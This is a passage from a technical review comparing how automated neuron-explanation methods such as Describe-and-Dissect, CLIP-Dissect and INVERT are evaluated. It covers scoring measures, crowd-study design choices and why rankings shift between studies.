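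### Two checks on the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues chose correlation because of two tests that simulate these two faults. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, the missing-labels test deletes about half of a concept's positive entries, and the extra-labels test adds false ones until the number of positive entries has doubled.

A measure passes if, in both tests, its score falls by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for more than 90 per cent of neurons. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. For six of the 18 measures, the table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

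| Measure | Where researchers have used it | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Judgements of top images, approximately | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Correlation | The two whole-range crowd studies | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Correlation on top and random inputs only | Studies of language-model neurons | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Intersection over union | Network Dissection | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
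| AUC, as in INVERT and CoSy | INVERT, CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | CoSy and, approximately, MAIA's automatic test | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |

Cosine similarity also passes. So do the F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Recall scores zero on the extra-labels test because adding labels can never turn a hit into a miss. The AUC used by INVERT and CoSy has the opposite bias. In the invented example, it would be 0.91 for "red collar" and 0.87 for "dog". Because of this bias, CoSy's ranking can't show which of two conflicting human studies is right.

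Most of the failures come from rare concepts. When a neuron activated on more than a tenth of inputs, every measure except recall detected the extra labels. When a neuron activates less often, the extra labels are too few among the many inactive inputs to noticeably change some measures, such as plain accuracy.

Adding a few random images doesn't solve this. When Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones, correlation failed. Suppose a label correctly fits all 500 of the example neuron's images but also wrongly fits 500 others. A random draw of 25 images has only about a 22 per cent chance of including any of those others. The MAIA study's photograph task, in which workers picked out one set of strongly activating images shown with three random sets, probably has the same weakness.

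The paper stresses that passing is a minimum requirement, and the choice among the passing measures could still affect a ranking. A label with a recall of 0.1 and a precision of 1 has a correlation of about 0.32 and an F1-score of 0.18. A label with a recall and precision of 0.25 scores 0.25 on both measures, so the first label ranks higher by correlation but lower by F1-score. The whole-range studies report only correlation, which is also the measure Linear Explanations comes closest to maximising.

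### Design choices with a measured effect

The clearest evidence is on how ratings are pooled, because Oikarinen and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways. Linear Explanations came first every time, but the places below it changed. On ResNet-50 in the final round, INVERT was second by majority vote, fourth with the uniform prior and second again with the SigLIP prior. The differences between INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect were negligible without the SigLIP prior, which gave INVERT a clear lead of 0.029 over Describe-and-Dissect.

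A similar switch occurred in the first round on the same network. Oikarinen and colleagues found Describe-and-Dissect slightly ahead of CLIP-Dissect with the uniform prior and slightly behind it (0.166 versus 0.182) with the SigLIP prior. The human answers don't establish either gap with confidence, so the order depended on the choice of prior.

Bai and colleagues asked participants for both ratings and votes. In the overall results, the two gave the same ranking except on ResNet-18, where the order of MILAN and Network Dissection changed.

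Several studies tested more than one layer or network. In the vote on ten images, Describe-and-Dissect came first on all eight layers, though its margin varied. In the final whole-range round with the SigLIP prior, MAIA was last on ResNet-50 and third on ViT-B/16. Nobody has run a whole-range study on early layers, where Describe-and-Dissect might still lead.

Only the automatic test with SigLIP measured the effect of label format. The crowd studies used only INVERT's one-concept labels, but Oikarinen and colleagues also scored its longer combinations in the automatic test. These raised INVERT's score on ResNet-50 from 0.187 to 0.234, well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.190, but lowered it on ViT-B/16 from 0.134 to 0.110. Longer labels raised the ViT-B/16 score of Linear Explanations, the eventual winner, from 0.297 to 0.349, so the one-concept rule lowered its score too. How much people prefer a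 polished phrase to a single word with the same meaning is still unknown.

### Design choices with an inferred or plausible effect

The effect of the range of images on the rankings is inferred from two studies. Nobody has asked the same workers about the same labels with both the top images and the whole range. The "ceiling" neuron in *GAN Dissection* shows that changing the images can reverse the verdict on a single label, but one neuron is little evidence about a ranking.

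The way researchers pick the top images could plausibly affect the rankings, but this effect is not established. Bai and colleagues used the images their own method ranked highest, and argued that this was the most accurate choice because their probing dataset included the image sets of earlier methods. That argument addresses the source of the images but not how to rank them. Ranking by maximum activation might have helped MILAN, but probably not CLIP-Dissect.

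The wording of the question could matter a great deal, but no study has tested this directly either. Kalibhat and colleagues asked a question that matched FALCON's own contrast step, and they did not report a second vote with a neutral question.

The choice of neurons may also have affected the rankings, but nobody has asked people to compare labels for the neurons that FALCON normally skips. The direction of the effect is clearer in the 2017 study, which kept only neurons with an approved human phrase. This must have favored the human phrases to some extent.

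Discarding answers is very unlikely to have put Describe-and-Dissect ahead of CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, though it may have changed the size of the lead. Bai and colleagues kept 1,744 votes and dropped 656. Among the votes they kept, Describe-and-Dissect had about 485 more than CLIP-Dissect. To draw level, CLIP-Dissect would have needed about three-quarters of the dropped votes, with none going to Describe-and-Dissect. The same calculation isn't possible for FALCON's vote because Kalibhat and colleagues don't report how many answers they rejected.

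Re-implementing a competing method can accidentally weaken it. The substitute language models in the whole-range studies probably did little harm to Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA. The lack of activation maps on ViT-B/16 is a bigger concern, because Describe-and-Dissect normally uses them to crop its images and may have run without that step on that network.

### Why Describe-and-Dissect lost its lead

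A great deal changed between the vote on ten images and the final whole-range round, although the requirements for workers stayed the same.

| | Vote on ten images | Final whole-range round |
|---|---|---|
| Images judged | The 10 strongest | 180 from the whole range |
| Question | Does the label describe most of these images, and which label is best? | Which of these images contain the concept? |
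| Labels on the screen | Four | One |
| Score | Mean rating and vote share | Correlation with activation |
| Treatment of answers | 27 per cent dropped | Three answers per image pooled |
| Use of SigLIP | None | To choose images and, in one version, as the prior |
| Networks | ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 |
| Layers | Four in each network | One late layer in each network |
| Neurons | 1,000 | 200 |
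| Images used to write the labels | ImageNet validation set and Broden | ImageNet validation set |
| Describe-and-Dissect's language model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 |
| Other entrants | MILAN and Network Dissection | Linear Explanations, INVERT and MAIA |

Both studies included Layer 4 of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the vote, workers picked Describe-and-Dissect's labels for that layer twice as often as CLIP-Dissect's and rated them 0.39 points higher. In the whole-range round, the two programs tied with the uniform prior. The network and the layer therefore can't explain the change. At most, the earlier layers made the original lead look slightly bigger, at 0.48 points rather than 0.39.

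The tie also rules out the SigLIP prior as the main cause, because the tie appears without it. The other methods in the comparison can't have mattered much either, because workers marked one concept at a time, so a label's correlation didn't depend on the other labels. In the earlier study, Describe-and-Dissect also led on individual ratings as well as votes. The new language model and the smaller set of images remain possible causes, but neither seems likely to eliminate a two-to-one lead.

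The difference between the two correlations has a standard error of about 0.012, so either program could be ahead by 0.024, roughly a quarter of its score. The study could have missed a modest real advantage for Describe-and-Dissect.

The remaining differences are the range of images, the question and the scoring, which all changed together. Under the correlation formula, a modest shortfall in precision could erase a lead in recall. If Describe-and-Dissect's labels had a recall of 0.8 and CLIP-Dissect's 0.6, the two would tie if Describe-and-Dissect's precision were three-quarters of CLIP-Dissect's. Workers in the vote could not see such a difference in precision. They were also choosing a description for a set of pictures, and a phrase like "dogs and their activities" suits that task better than it suits a question about whether one picture contains it.

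The wider range of images and the plainer question probably both reduced the lead, but how much each contributed is unknown. A small experiment could separate their effects by having workers judge whether the concept appears in each of the ten images that most strongly activate a neuron, one image at a time. The range of images would be the main cause of Describe-and-Dissect's fall if it still won easily, and the question would be the main cause if its lead disappeared. Three workers could do this for both programs on 100 neurons for about $24, at the price per image that Oikarinen and colleagues paid.

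Automatic scores don't settle the ranking. The SigLIP screen of all 2,048 neurons in Layer 4 of ResNet-50 put CLIP-Dissect clearly ahead, but Zaigrajew and colleagues, who also used SigLIP to compute correlations, found Describe-and-Dissect ahead on all four of their convolutional networks.

In the crowd results, Describe-and-Dissect fell clearly below CLIP-Dissect on only one network, ViT-B/16. The gap was clear in both rounds with the SigLIP prior, but only in the first round with the uniform prior. The missing activation maps may have contributed to all three gaps, and a possible SigLIP bias toward plain nouns may have widened the two that used its prior.

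### When the strongest images are enough

Top-image judgements are much cheaper than whole-range ones. Bai and colleagues paid 24 cents for three people to judge four labels for a neuron. The same four labels would cost $8.64 in the final whole-range round, about 30 times as much after allowing for the platform's fees. A researcher developing a labeller could use the top-image test to discard bad versions and save the whole-range test for the final comparison.

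Recall is a flawed measure but still useful. For neurons whose concept was known, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* scored every pairing of neuron and concept and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where guessing gets about 0 and a perfect measure gets 1, recall got 0.67 and correlation 0.88.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly are also what people usually look at first when they inspect it. If a label is meant as a caption for those images, the right test is whether it fits them. Rough labels can also be good enough for sorting neurons. Bai and colleagues used Describe-and-Dissect on a network that classifies satellite images by land cover. Removing the 42 per cent of Layer 4 neurons whose labels mentioned fishing didn't change accuracy, while removing the 30 per cent labelled pink or purple reduced it from 95 per cent to 24 per cent. The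 labels separated neurons that mattered for accuracy from neurons that didn't, even though "fishing" is an implausible description of what a land-cover neuron detects.

The screen is most promising for units that respond to only one thing, as the features of sparse autoencoders may do. A label like "red collar" would be less likely to pass. "Animal" would still pass for a unit that responds only to dogs, because all of its top images show dogs. This problem may be worse for sparse autoencoder features, since many of them activate very rarely and a label that fits few images can still be far too broad. Adding a few near misses to the screen, as in FALCON's vote, would catch some of these labels with little extra work.
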